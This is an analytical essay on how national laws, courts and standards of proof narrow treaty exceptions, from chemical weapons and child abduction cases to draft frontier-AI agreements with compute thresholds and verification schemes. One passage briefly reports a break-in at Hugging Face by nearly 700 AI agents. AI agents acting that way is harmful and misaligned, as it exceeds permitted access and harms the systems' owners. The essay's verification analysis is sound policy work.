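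After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. Under this agreement, a state reports more of its nuclear work, including uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and lets inspectors into more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The United States signed a version in 1998, which took effect in 2009. It follows the model but adds an exclusion for national security.

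| | State without nuclear weapons | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Why it accepts inspections | The 1968 treaty requires them | It volunteered |
| Reasons for managed access | Information useful to bomb-makers, safety and physical security, commercial secrets | The same, and national security |
| May it keep the IAEA away from a site entirely? | No general right to do so | Yes, if access would reveal activities with direct national security significance |

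A state without nuclear weapons may use managed access only if the IAEA can still do what it needs to rule out undeclared nuclear material. Under its one military exception, such a state may remove nuclear material from ordinary inspection for a use such as powering a submarine, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. The United States, by contrast, decides for itself when its exclusion applies.

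The American exclusion breaches no obligation, because it is part of the agreement that the IAEA accepted. It also does less damage than the President's power to refuse a chemical inspection, although the two provisions use similar language. The 1968 treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so an inspector kept out of an American weapons laboratory misses only what is lawful and already known to be there. But the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the United States, like every other party, from having chemical weapons, and a laboratory closed to inspectors could contain them.

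### Why governments protect themselves

American power is part of the explanation. The other parties wanted the United States in the Chemical Weapons Convention and were unlikely to push it out over a provision that no president had used. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *c*, the harm a state suffers from censure for doing less than the treaty requires. A small state that gave its president the same authority would probably face more suspicion.

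Weaker states also fall short of the treaty, but often because they have not passed a law to implement it. Of the 27 parties without a reported law, only nine answered the OPCW's latest request for information, and governments told it they lacked staff and expertise. Companies and laboratories in a state without a law are exempt from criminal penalties by default, whereas the American legislature had ample legal expertise and chose its exemptions deliberately.

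States can also bargain for exemptions while they negotiate a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state decide whether to declare chemical weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. This exemption suited countries with old arsenals, and all of them could use it, regardless of their power.

The other part of the explanation is that inspections burden the state itself. A defence ministry knows which laboratory it wants to protect and can put its case to the drafters before the bill reaches parliament. In the earlier calculation, *v*, the value the government places on the protected conduct, is high because some of that conduct is the government's own. Large companies can get similar attention, as American chemical firms did when Congress let them claim compensation.

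## Can courts restore an exception that a national law has narrowed?

Unlike defence ministries and large companies, patients, lecturers and independent researchers often discover that an exception is missing only once the law is in force. They may then have to rely on a judge, who may be able to interpret the statute to fit the treaty or, in some countries, strike it down as unconstitutional.

### Reading statutes to agree with treaties

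In 1800, during an undeclared naval war, the US Congress banned trade with France by people who lived in the United States or were under its protection. An American captain seized the schooner *Charming Betsy*, whose owner was born in Connecticut but had become a subject of Denmark, which was neutral. The Supreme Court ruled in 1804 that the ban did not apply to him. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that an act of Congress "ought never to be construed to violate the law of nations" if another reading is possible. American courts still follow this rule, the Charming Betsy canon, and also use it to avoid reading statutes in ways that violate treaties.

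The EU has a similar rule. Its Court of Justice held in 1996 that courts must, as far as possible, interpret EU legislation consistently with the international agreements the EU has joined. Hix (2013), in *Indirect Effect of International Agreements*, calls this "indirect effect" because the treaty influences how a court applies a domestic rule, whereas under direct effect the court could set the rule aside. EU courts generally refuse to annul EU laws for breaching TRIPS and other WTO agreements, so interpretation is the main way such an agreement can help someone in court.

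Courts in many other states interpret statutes this way, and some use treaties that do not yet bind their state. Binder and Brölmann describe an Italian case in which the supreme court interpreted domestic rules in light of a biomedicine convention that Italy had not ratified. They add that domestic law would have prevailed if the two had conflicted.

The method therefore works only if the statute can be read in more than one way. If the toxin statute bans production "without lawful purpose" and the treaty requires an exemption for research, a judge can treat research as a lawful purpose. But if parliament instead banned production "for any purpose, including research", the judge cannot interpret the statute to allow it.

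### When both readings comply

Consistent interpretation does much less for a permissive exception, however vague the statute. Suppose the judge can read the ban narrowly, as *L*₁, which covers making the toxin for weapons and for sale, or broadly, as *L*₂, which also covers research. The treaty requires a ban only on the first two activities, *R*, so

$$R \subseteq L_1 \subset L_2$$

Both readings include everything the treaty requires. If the exception is permissive, neither reading breaches the treaty, so a rule against breaching treaties gives the judge no reason to prefer *L*₁. If the exception is compulsory, *L*₂ breaches the treaty because it overlaps with the protected conduct *E*, so the judge should choose *L*₁.

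The canon can even lead a court to read an exception narrowly. Suppose a country's patent law exempts "research", and a company claims this covers a large trial run of a patented drug. TRIPS allows only limited exceptions, so a judge who wants to avoid a breach has a reason to read "research" narrowly. The judge has no equally strong reason to read it broadly, because TRIPS does not require a research exception.

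A judge may still use the treaty as evidence of what the legislature intended, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond*. Hix distinguishes this use of a treaty, as inspiration or persuasive authority, from consistent interpretation. A defendant could argue that parliament passed the statute to carry out the toxin treaty and probably did not intend to go further. That argument is reasonable, but a prosecutor can reply that parliament knew it could go further and chose to do so.

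Even when an exception survives in a statute, courts often interpret it strictly so that it does not override the general rule. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice took this approach to a copyright exception for temporary copies, in a case about a company that scanned newspapers and printed eleven-word extracts. Two years later, in a dispute over football broadcasts, it added that a strict interpretation must still leave the exception effective, so how much a strict reading narrows an exception depends on the court.

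### The child abduction convention

The 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction shows what judges can and cannot undo. It applies when someone, usually a parent, wrongfully takes a child to another country or keeps the child there. A court in that country must normally order the child's prompt return to the country where the child was living, whose courts then decide custody. Otherwise a parent could choose a more sympathetic court by moving the child abroad.

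Under Article 13(1)(b), a court "is not bound to order the return" if the person opposing it establishes a grave risk that return would harm the child physically or psychologically, or otherwise put the child in an intolerable situation. The exception is permissive, so the court may still order return. Unusually, the choice belongs to the judge in each case as well as to the legislature. The Convention does not specify how convincing the proof must be.

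The US Congress set the standards of proof in its implementing law of 1988, the International Child Abduction Remedies Act. Under the text on GovInfo, the parent seeking return must prove the wrongful removal by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The parent opposing return must prove a grave risk by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard. Lawyers sometimes put it at about 75 per cent, though the Act sets no figure. On that scale, a mother opposing return loses if she persuades the judge that a grave risk is 65 per cent likely, although the same degree of proof would be enough for the father to establish wrongful removal.

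Congress also described the Convention's exceptions as "narrow" in the Act's findings, available on GovInfo. The Convention's official explanatory report had already supported a restrictive reading. But the report also says that a person's interest in avoiding physical or psychological danger takes priority over the interest in returning a child. That does not settle how a court should treat a danger that is likely but not certain.

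Some American appeals courts then made the exception harder to use. From 1999 the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states held that the Convention required return "if at all possible". A trial judge who found a grave risk still had to examine every measure that might make return safe, including measures neither parent had proposed. Two other federal appeals courts also required judges to consider protective measures, while three did not always require this.

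### What *Golan v. Saada* changed

The Supreme Court considered the rule in the case of Narkis Golan, an American who had married an Italian, Isacco Saada, and lived with him in Milan. In 2018 she took their two-year-old son to New York for a wedding and moved into a domestic violence shelter instead of going back. Saada asked a federal court to order the boy's return. The trial judge found that Saada had been violent towards Golan, often in front of the child. According to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, the judge also found that Golan had proved a grave risk by clear and convincing evidence.

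The judge nevertheless ordered the boy's return, because the appeals court's rule required her to look for protective measures. Saada had offered to stay away from Golan, start therapy and pay her $30,000. The appeals court found these promises largely unenforceable but told the judge to look for better measures. She spent nine months doing so, during which an Italian court issued a protective order. She then ordered the boy's return again and required Saada to pay Golan $150,000.

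In *Golan v. Saada* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement to examine every possible protective measure. The Convention neither requires nor forbids judges to consider such measures, and the Act requires them to decide cases "in accordance with the Convention", so the appeals court had added a condition found in neither text. The justices also objected that the requirement put return above the child's safety and caused delay, although the Convention requires courts to act quickly.

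| Obstacle for the parent opposing return | Who created it | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm must amount to a grave risk | The treaty | Remains |
| Proof must be clear and convincing | Congress | Remains |
| The judge must examine every possible protective measure | Some appeal courts | Gone |
| The judge may order return despite a grave risk | The treaty | Remains |

The Supreme Court could remove the appeals court's addition because judges had created it. The Court described Congress's standard of proof without questioning it, and Golan, who had met that standard, had no reason to challenge it. A parent who failed to meet it would struggle to use the Charming Betsy canon, because Congress's words are clear and a court that orders return when the risk is unproven is following the treaty's general rule. Golan's case also shows that "clear and convincing" is not an impossibly high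 standard, which would undercut an argument that it defeats the exception in bad faith.

The discretion that the Supreme Court restored was limited. Garbolino (2022) explains in *Case Commentary* that judges need not look for measures that nobody has raised, but should still address those that a parent proposes or the circumstances obviously suggest. When Golan's case went back to the trial judge, the judge used her new discretion to order the child's return for the third time.

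Golan died suddenly in October 2022, while her appeal against that order was pending. In January 2024, the trial judge refused to order the boy's return to Italy (Donnelly, 2024, *Saada v. Golan*). By then the boy had post-traumatic stress disorder, nobody had decided where he would live there, and he might have had to stay in an institution. These changes explain the refusal better than the Supreme Court's ruling does.

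### A lower standard of proof in Britain

Parliament implemented the Convention in 1985 by giving most of its text the force of law in a schedule to the statute. It added no special standard of proof. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court held in *In re E* that the ordinary standard applied, so a parent need only show that the exception is more likely than not to apply. The court also saw no need to read the exception narrowly, because the words "grave" and "intolerable" already restrict it.

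But British courts pay close attention to protective measures. If the parents dispute an allegation of violence, the judge first asks whether it would create a grave risk to the child if true, and then whether anything could protect the child. In *In re E*, the court upheld an order returning two girls to Norway. A parent in London therefore has less to prove than one in New York, but may still lose because a foreign court can issue a protective order. EU law went further and prohibited judges, in cases between member states, from refusing return because of grave risk if adequate protection was in place. The EU legislature could thus impose a limit similar to the one that American judges had no authority to add.

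Nobody has measured in how many cases the American standard determines the outcome. The latest global survey, *Global Report* (Lowe and Stephens, 2024), covers requests for return that national authorities received in 2021. Courts decided 808 of these requests and refused 35 per cent of them, up from 28 per cent in the 2015 survey. Refusals made up only 13 per cent of all requests with a known outcome, because many cases end in an agreement, a withdrawal or no decision.

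Courts gave grave risk as a reason, alone or with others, in 107 of the 240 refusals whose reasons are known. They therefore refused return on this ground in between 13 and 19 per cent of the cases they decided, depending on how many of the 43 refusals with unknown reasons also relied on it. Grave risk's share of refusals with known reasons rose from 25 per cent in 2015 to 45 per cent in 2021. Courts evidently still apply the exception, even though they tend to read it strictly.

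The survey does not count parents who argued grave risk and failed. It would also record a case like Golan's first trial simply as a return, even though the judge found a grave risk. A low refusal rate in one country could reflect a high standard of proof, weaker claims, or better protection abroad. The pandemic may also have affected the 2021 figures, particularly how long cases took.

### Constitutional review

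Without finding any conflict between the statute and the treaty, a constitutional court can ask whether the statute restricts a constitutional right more than necessary. If it does, an exception that is optional under the treaty may become compulsory within that country. Such a ruling does not put the state in breach, because the treaty permits the exception. This was the situation in the Colombian and Argentine drug cases.

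In July 2005, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court restored a protection that the national law had omitted. The European arrest warrant was created by an EU framework decision, which, like a directive, left states to write the national law. It required member states to surrender suspects to one another, including their own citizens, but a state could refuse if the alleged offence took place wholly or partly on its own territory. Germany's 2004 implementing law did not make adequate use of this option. It also barred suspects from going to court to challenge the government's final decision to surrender them.

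Spain wanted to try a Hamburg businessman with German and Syrian nationality for allegedly supporting al-Qaeda. He complained to Germany's constitutional court, which found that the legislature should have used the room left by the EU framework decision to protect citizens from extradition, especially for conduct with a strong connection to Germany. Interpreting German law consistently with the framework decision could hardly have produced this result, since Germany did not breach the decision by surrendering more people than it had to.

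The court declared the whole statute void, and parliament passed a new one in 2006 with stronger protection for Germans accused over conduct in Germany. The ruling thus restored the exception, but for about a year it also left Germany unable to fulfil its duty to surrender its own citizens under European arrest warrants, which other EU states had reason to resent.

Courts can use this route only in some countries and for some interests. Dutch courts may review acts of parliament against some treaty provisions but not against the constitution. British courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force until parliament or the government changes it. Most constitutions protect personal liberty, but few give pharmacies a right to import cheaper medicines.

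### Time, money and access to the courts

Under the Hague Convention, a parent may ask for an explanation if a court has not decided within six weeks. Golan's case lasted five years and four months, and her son was seven when it ended. Most cases are much shorter, but refusals in Lowe and Stephens' survey took an average of 268 days from the date the authorities received the request. Of the cases that went to court, 42 per cent involved an appeal.

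The rules on costs also favour the parent seeking return. Under the Act, an American court that orders return must also order the losing parent to pay the other side's necessary expenses, including legal fees, unless this would be clearly inappropriate. The Act has no matching rule for a parent who successfully relies on an exception. A mother who thinks she has a fair but uncertain case therefore has to consider that she may have to pay her husband's legal bill as well as her own.

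The person whom the exception protects may not be a party to the case. After Golan's death, the Children's Law Center, which represented her son in the New York family court, asked to join the federal case. Donnelly denied the request and let Saada name Golan's sister as the new respondent. Donnelly also appointed an independent psychologist to examine the boy, and the findings became central to her refusal to order his return. But because the boy had no lawyer of his own in the federal case, he depended on the judge to seek that evidence.

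A parent in Golan's position is already in court because the other parent has brought the case, but the chemist would have to start one. Before any prosecution, American federal courts generally hear a challenge to a criminal statute only if the challenger faces a credible threat of being charged. If no prosecutor has shown interest in toxin research, a judge may dismiss her case without considering the exception. She could instead make the toxin and argue the exception if she is charged, but she would risk prison if the court disagreed.

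## Which exceptions and safeguards would an agreement on frontier AI contain?

No treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Governments have issued declarations and opened talks, but no state appears to have accepted a binding limit on these models that other states can verify. Most of the relevant exceptions and safeguards therefore exist only in drafts.

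### What exists in late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, to enter into force. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cap training or provide for inspections.

The convention has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with the rights it protects. Developers do most of the work on a frontier model before release, so the convention hardly applies to the stage that a limit on training would restrict.

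The other arrangements are political. In September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same month, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call sets no technical threshold, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November governments and AI companies pledged in a Paris declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious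 incidents.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese account). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation on the same trip, which makes a binding agreement unlikely for now.

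Even a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents raises the same questions as a treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

### A draft that counts operations

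Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. They want to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI. They accept that the political will for this does not exist, and describe the numbers in the draft as guesses for negotiators to revise.

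The draft would put the United States and China on an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other states could join the council later. A technical body under a Director-General would run the system day to day.

The main limits apply to training compute. A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For *n* chips that each perform *r* operations a second, with a share *u* of their capacity in use for *t* seconds, the total is

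$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

Under the draft, states would have to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could pass the reporting threshold unnoticed in just over a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level.

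Developers were already exceeding the upper threshold in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Their owners could keep running them but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The limit on clusters would also apply outside AI companies, since Scher and colleagues say it would cover every supercomputer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than a hobbyist would spend but within a university's budget.

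The table sorts the main clauses by whether they impose a duty, give permission or leave the matter to an official.

| Clause in the draft | Kind |
|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no retraining of older models above 10²³ | Duty |
| Report runs above 10²² FLOP before they start | Duty |
| Approval of those runs by American and Chinese inspectors | Discretion |
| Training below 10²² FLOP without international oversight | Permission |
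| Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities | Permission, if nobody links or moves them to evade the limit |
| Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery | Permission, with limits that officials can change |
| Exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles | Discretion |
| Use only approved techniques above 10²² FLOP | Duty, but officials write the list |
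| Supervised and logged access to training data | Duty |
| Inspectors may not take data out of the facility | Duty |
| Less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites | Discretion |

None of the permissions clearly requires a state to let anyone do what the agreement permits. The clause on small training runs lets states and the organisations within them train "without oversight or approval" from the technical body, but it does not mention national authorities, so it is probably only a permissive exception.

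### How firm is the freedom to train small models?

Officials can lower the thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can do so at once for thirty days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. There is a good reason for this power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A threshold meant to hold capability constant would then have to fall after *y* years to

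$$T(y) = \frac{10^{22}}{3^{y}}$$

After two years it would be about 10²¹ FLOP. The limit on unmonitored clusters would shrink in the same proportion, from 16 H100s to fewer than two.

To prevent this, the draft would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over scattered computers. A technical division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. These limits are the draft's most intrusive part, but if they worked, they would help keep small-scale training unrestricted.

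Research that is allowed under one rule may also be banned under the other. For example, a doctoral student might train a tiny model, far below 10²² FLOP, to test a new method that could cut the cost of training by 90%. The run is too small to need approval, but the research itself may be banned. A student who uses a standard method to train a similarly small model to detect tumours would be safe under both rules. Under the draft, research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This exception is part of the definition of restricted research, which should help it survive in national law, as with the definition of chemical weapons. But the technical division can change the definition, and many methods for detecting tumours are also useful for building general models.

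The draft allows more freedom to run existing models than to train models. This rests on the view of Scher and colleagues in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that monitoring use would become harder as models improved. The incidents that VOA describes, such as the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models, happened while models were running. Negotiators who started from this draft today would probably have to reconsider how much use to leave unrestricted.

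### Exceptions that depend on approval

Suppose a German hospital group wants to train a model on patient scans, using standard methods and 5 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could complete the run in about five weeks. Germany would have to report the run in advance, and the hospital would have to disclose all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the facility, and either could withhold approval or demand changes.

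The exception for medical technology may help the hospital, but only if the technical body has granted it. Under the draft, the body "may authorize specific carveouts" for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could give the hospital a presumption of approval, or even allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Either the United States or China could veto a carve-out. The article on training sets no deadline for a decision and does not require reasons for a refusal.

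If the hospital trained the model without authorisation, it could not defend itself by proving its medical purpose, because under the draft's definitions unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a chemical's legality depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The draft's presumption means that inspectors do not have to argue about motives, which are hard to prove, but it also makes the exception unavailable to anyone who has not obtained approval first.

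Safety evaluators sometimes have to retrain a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous, so a limit on retraining also limits testing. An evaluator who wanted to use more than 10²³ FLOP on an older model would need the body responsible for stopping dangerous development to grant an exception.

Above 10²² FLOP, any technique not on the approved list is forbidden, which also reverses the usual rule that whatever is not prohibited is allowed. An outdated list would therefore forbid too much, whereas the chemical treaty's Schedules, when they omitted novichoks, left the ban in some national laws too narrow. Besides limiting the run itself, the list would help inspectors detect banned research, because an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be evidence of it.

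Several reasons favor official discretion over fixed exceptions. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a broad exception for "medical" models could exempt a general-purpose model with a medical label. A fixed exception might also become dangerous faster than states could amend the treaty. These reasons support letting officials decide, but they do not justify making an applicant wait indefinitely for a decision.

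### A treaty with conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive "conditional" treaty. Development above a compute threshold would require strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A large model would therefore be lawful unless an institute stopped it, whereas Scher and colleagues would prohibit it unless the technical body made an exception.

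Their review of earlier proposals shows how much the result depends on the number. For the hospital's run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, the result would be as follows.

| Proposal or law | Lowest compute threshold (FLOP) | Would it cover the hospital's run? |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Yes |
| Bilge | 10²³ | No |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | No |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | No, unless another of its criteria applied |
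| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | No |

A higher threshold protects the hospital better than a medical exception does, because the hospital needs no permission and no one has to decide whether its model is medical. But a higher threshold also makes it easier to build a dangerous model below the limit by using improved algorithms.

Under a conditional treaty, the uncertainty for developers above the threshold moves to the audit. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations are immature and that rewording a test can change a model's score considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model that can answer hard questions about biology will not necessarily help an amateur make a weapon, although one that cannot answer them is probably harmless in that respect.

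Because the tests are so uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti, one researcher in the review, wants tests strong enough to persuade governments that a model is dangerous, which in effect puts the burden on regulators. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. A conditional treaty might stop nearly as much training as a ban if an institute paused every model that could not be proved safe, but the institute might act too late if it waited for proof of danger.

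### What inspectors would need to see

The rules of an agreement largely determine which secrets its inspectors must see.

| Question for inspectors | Evidence | Secret at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state declared all its large clusters? | Locations, chip types and serial numbers | Military computing capacity, and possible targets |
| Are the chips training a model or running one? | Power use and network traffic | Volume and nature of a company's business |
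| How large was the training run? | Logs, code and repeated calculations | Training methods |
| Did the developer use only approved techniques? | The training code | New algorithms |
| Does the model have dangerous capabilities? | Tests on the model | The model itself |
| Is anyone doing banned research? | Interviews and employment records | Researchers' private lives and employers' plans |

Inspectors can answer some of these questions without learning much else about a facility. Training a large model with current methods requires fast connections between chips, but much slower ones are enough to run it. An inspector who finds only slow cables therefore has fairly good evidence that nobody is training a large model there, and does not need to know what customers are asking the model.

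The size of a training run is harder to verify confidentially, but inspectors could do it by having parts of the run repeated. The draft lists repeated calculations among its methods and leaves the design to the technical body. In one possible design, the operator would divide the run into segments, save the model after each one and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every saved file. The fingerprint would show whether anyone later altered the file without revealing its contents. Inspectors would choose segments at random, and a sealed computer inside the facility would repeat them and report only whether the results agreed.

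Suppose an operator has falsified 5 per cent of the segments. If the inspectors test 60 of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

They could therefore catch most such cheating without seeing the model or taking away any data. Chips do not always round numbers identically, so the two sides would have to agree on a margin of error, which an operator might exploit. Repeating declared work also would not detect chips that the state has hidden.

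The list of approved techniques makes confidentiality much harder to protect. Under managed access, a shipyard accused of hiding nerve agent can cover a submarine's hull, because the hull is not evidence of a violation. A company's training code is secret too, but somebody has to read it to make sure that it contains no new method. Under the draft, the readers would include representatives of the two countries that compete most directly in AI. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could protect companies' methods far better.

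The draft protects the training data by requiring that access be supervised and logged, with protection against copying. Reviewers may work at the facility or through secure systems. Scher and colleagues want these rules to protect health records, bank data, trade secrets and classified material. A developer cannot use the rules to avoid inspection, because insufficient access is a ground for refusing the training run.

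The model itself has less protection. Inspectors may not carry data out of the facility, but the state must give the technical body saved copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The body must follow "robust security practices", but it must also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The training article does not specify whether that information includes the model. A company would want to know this before handing over a copy, because a leak cannot be undone.

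Scher and colleagues hope that secure mechanisms built into chips will eventually allow remote monitoring, which may reduce the need for foreign inspectors. They cite an estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access. They list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the risks of their proposal.

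The draft agreement would cover military and intelligence data centres, though the technical body might rely more on automated monitoring there and admit foreign inspectors less often. The Council of Europe's convention, which restricts far less, excludes national defence altogether. Such an exemption would defeat a limit on training, because a government could move a prohibited project to an army base. If the technical body could not adequately verify an intelligence agency's AI chips, the agency would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

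## What could national laws do to the exceptions of an AI agreement?

No state has implemented an agreement that limits frontier AI, so what follows is inference from what happened to exceptions in earlier treaties and from the AI laws that legislators would probably amend or copy. The clauses come from the draft by Scher and colleagues because it is detailed enough to test against hypothetical national laws.

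### A licence for eight chips

A university team has eight H100s and wants to train a small model that finds tumours in scans. The run takes ten days at half the chips' speed in FP8, a low-precision number format. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so the total is

$$8 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 \times 864{,}000 \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

The draft leaves this run unrestricted because it stays below 10²² operations. But if the team's parliament required a licence for any run above 10²¹, the team would need one, because the run would pass that threshold after about 35 hours.

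A parliament could choose 10²¹ without being hostile to research. Miotti and Wasil proposed the same number for an international agreement. A parliament might also choose a low trigger because algorithms improve. At the pace that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²² operations today would take about 10²¹ in two years, so a legislature that expects to revisit its statute only once a decade might reasonably start low.

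The licence does not breach the draft, which promises only that the international technical body will leave small runs alone, but it could slow the team badly. If each licence takes 30 days and each run depends on the results of the last one, the team can complete about nine runs a year instead of 36. As with morphine, the other parties to the agreement lose nothing, so nobody outside the country has much reason to complain.

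This over-implementation might weaken verification indirectly, although inspectors can still see everything they could see before. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and a doctoral student who once trained a model without a licence has a reason to avoid inspectors. Officials who have to license tumour detectors also have less time to look for hidden clusters. Both effects are speculative and probably small.

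### A hospital without its presumption

The German hospital group from the earlier example needs 5 × 10²² operations, so its run requires approval. Suppose the technical body has granted medical models a presumption of approval, as the draft allows, but Germany's implementing law doesn't mention it. The law forbids any run above 10²² operations unless a ministry is "satisfied that the model poses no risk to public safety".

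The hospital now needs permission from both the technical body and the ministry, but the presumption binds only the technical body. An official who is 70 per cent sure that nobody could turn the model into a general-purpose one would approve it under the presumption but refuse it under the ministry's test. The American standard of proof in child abduction cases has a similar effect, since the exception remains in the law but fewer people can prove that it covers them.

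The same law could omit a safeguard through careless copying. In the draft, one sentence requires the state to report all training code and data for such a run, and the next limits the technical body's staff to supervised and logged access. If a drafter copied the first sentence and left the second for later regulations, the hospital might have to send the ministry every patient's scans. Even this would probably not breach the draft, because its safeguards cover the technical body's staff and not a national ministry.

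Patients could sue under data-protection law, and companies could sue over their trade secrets. In the United States, developers might also invoke the constitutional protection of free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that this protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Courts might therefore treat limits on training or releasing models as prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. Whether such limits survive would depend largely on how specific they are. A law that drops the agreement's exceptions is less specific, so courts could be more likely to strike down the restriction itself.

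The law on this is unsettled. Scher and colleagues point to the 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, which the government dropped before the Supreme Court could rule. A clearer warning comes from Germany, where the constitutional court voided the country's entire first statute on the European arrest warrant because it neglected a protection. If a court voided an AI statute in the same way, inspectors might lose their legal right to enter data centres until parliament passed a new one.

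Lost safeguards can also make governments offer less access in the first place. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, describes the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed to tell some underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

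AI monitoring could reveal secrets even if no inspector copied a file. As the article points out, a series of summary reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. A state that sees another party's law drop its confidentiality rules would have good reason to share less.

### A laboratory outside the law

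In the third case, the national law covers only private bodies. A defence laboratory has 2,000 H100s. At half capacity they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the laboratory passes the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in under six days.

The exemption alone need not breach the agreement. Under the draft, each state promises not to conduct such training itself, and it could keep that promise by ordering its laboratories to obey. The state would breach the agreement when the laboratory exceeds the limit or turns inspectors away. Similarly, the American president's power to refuse a chemical weapons inspection does not breach a treaty until a president uses it.

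But exempting a laboratory under national law immediately weakens verification, which depends on records that the law requires people to keep. The agreement in the War on the Rocks article would require the United States and China to declare large training runs. It assumes that each country's law makes laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters produce records that nobody can secretly alter, but an exempt laboratory would not have to produce them.

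Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation at any site they can check, and let *q* be the probability that a violation happens at an exempt site. Their overall chance of detecting it is

$$D = 0.95\,(1 - q)$$

If the laboratory held a tenth of the country's chips and violations occurred at random, *D* would be about 0.86. But a government that wanted to cheat would do so at the exempt laboratory, making *q* 1 and *D* zero, however carefully the inspectors check everyone else.

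Scher and colleagues think foreign intelligence services can probably locate data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether they can find those with 1,000, so a laboratory with 2,000 might escape detection. Even if a satellite found the building, it could not show whether the chips inside were training a model.

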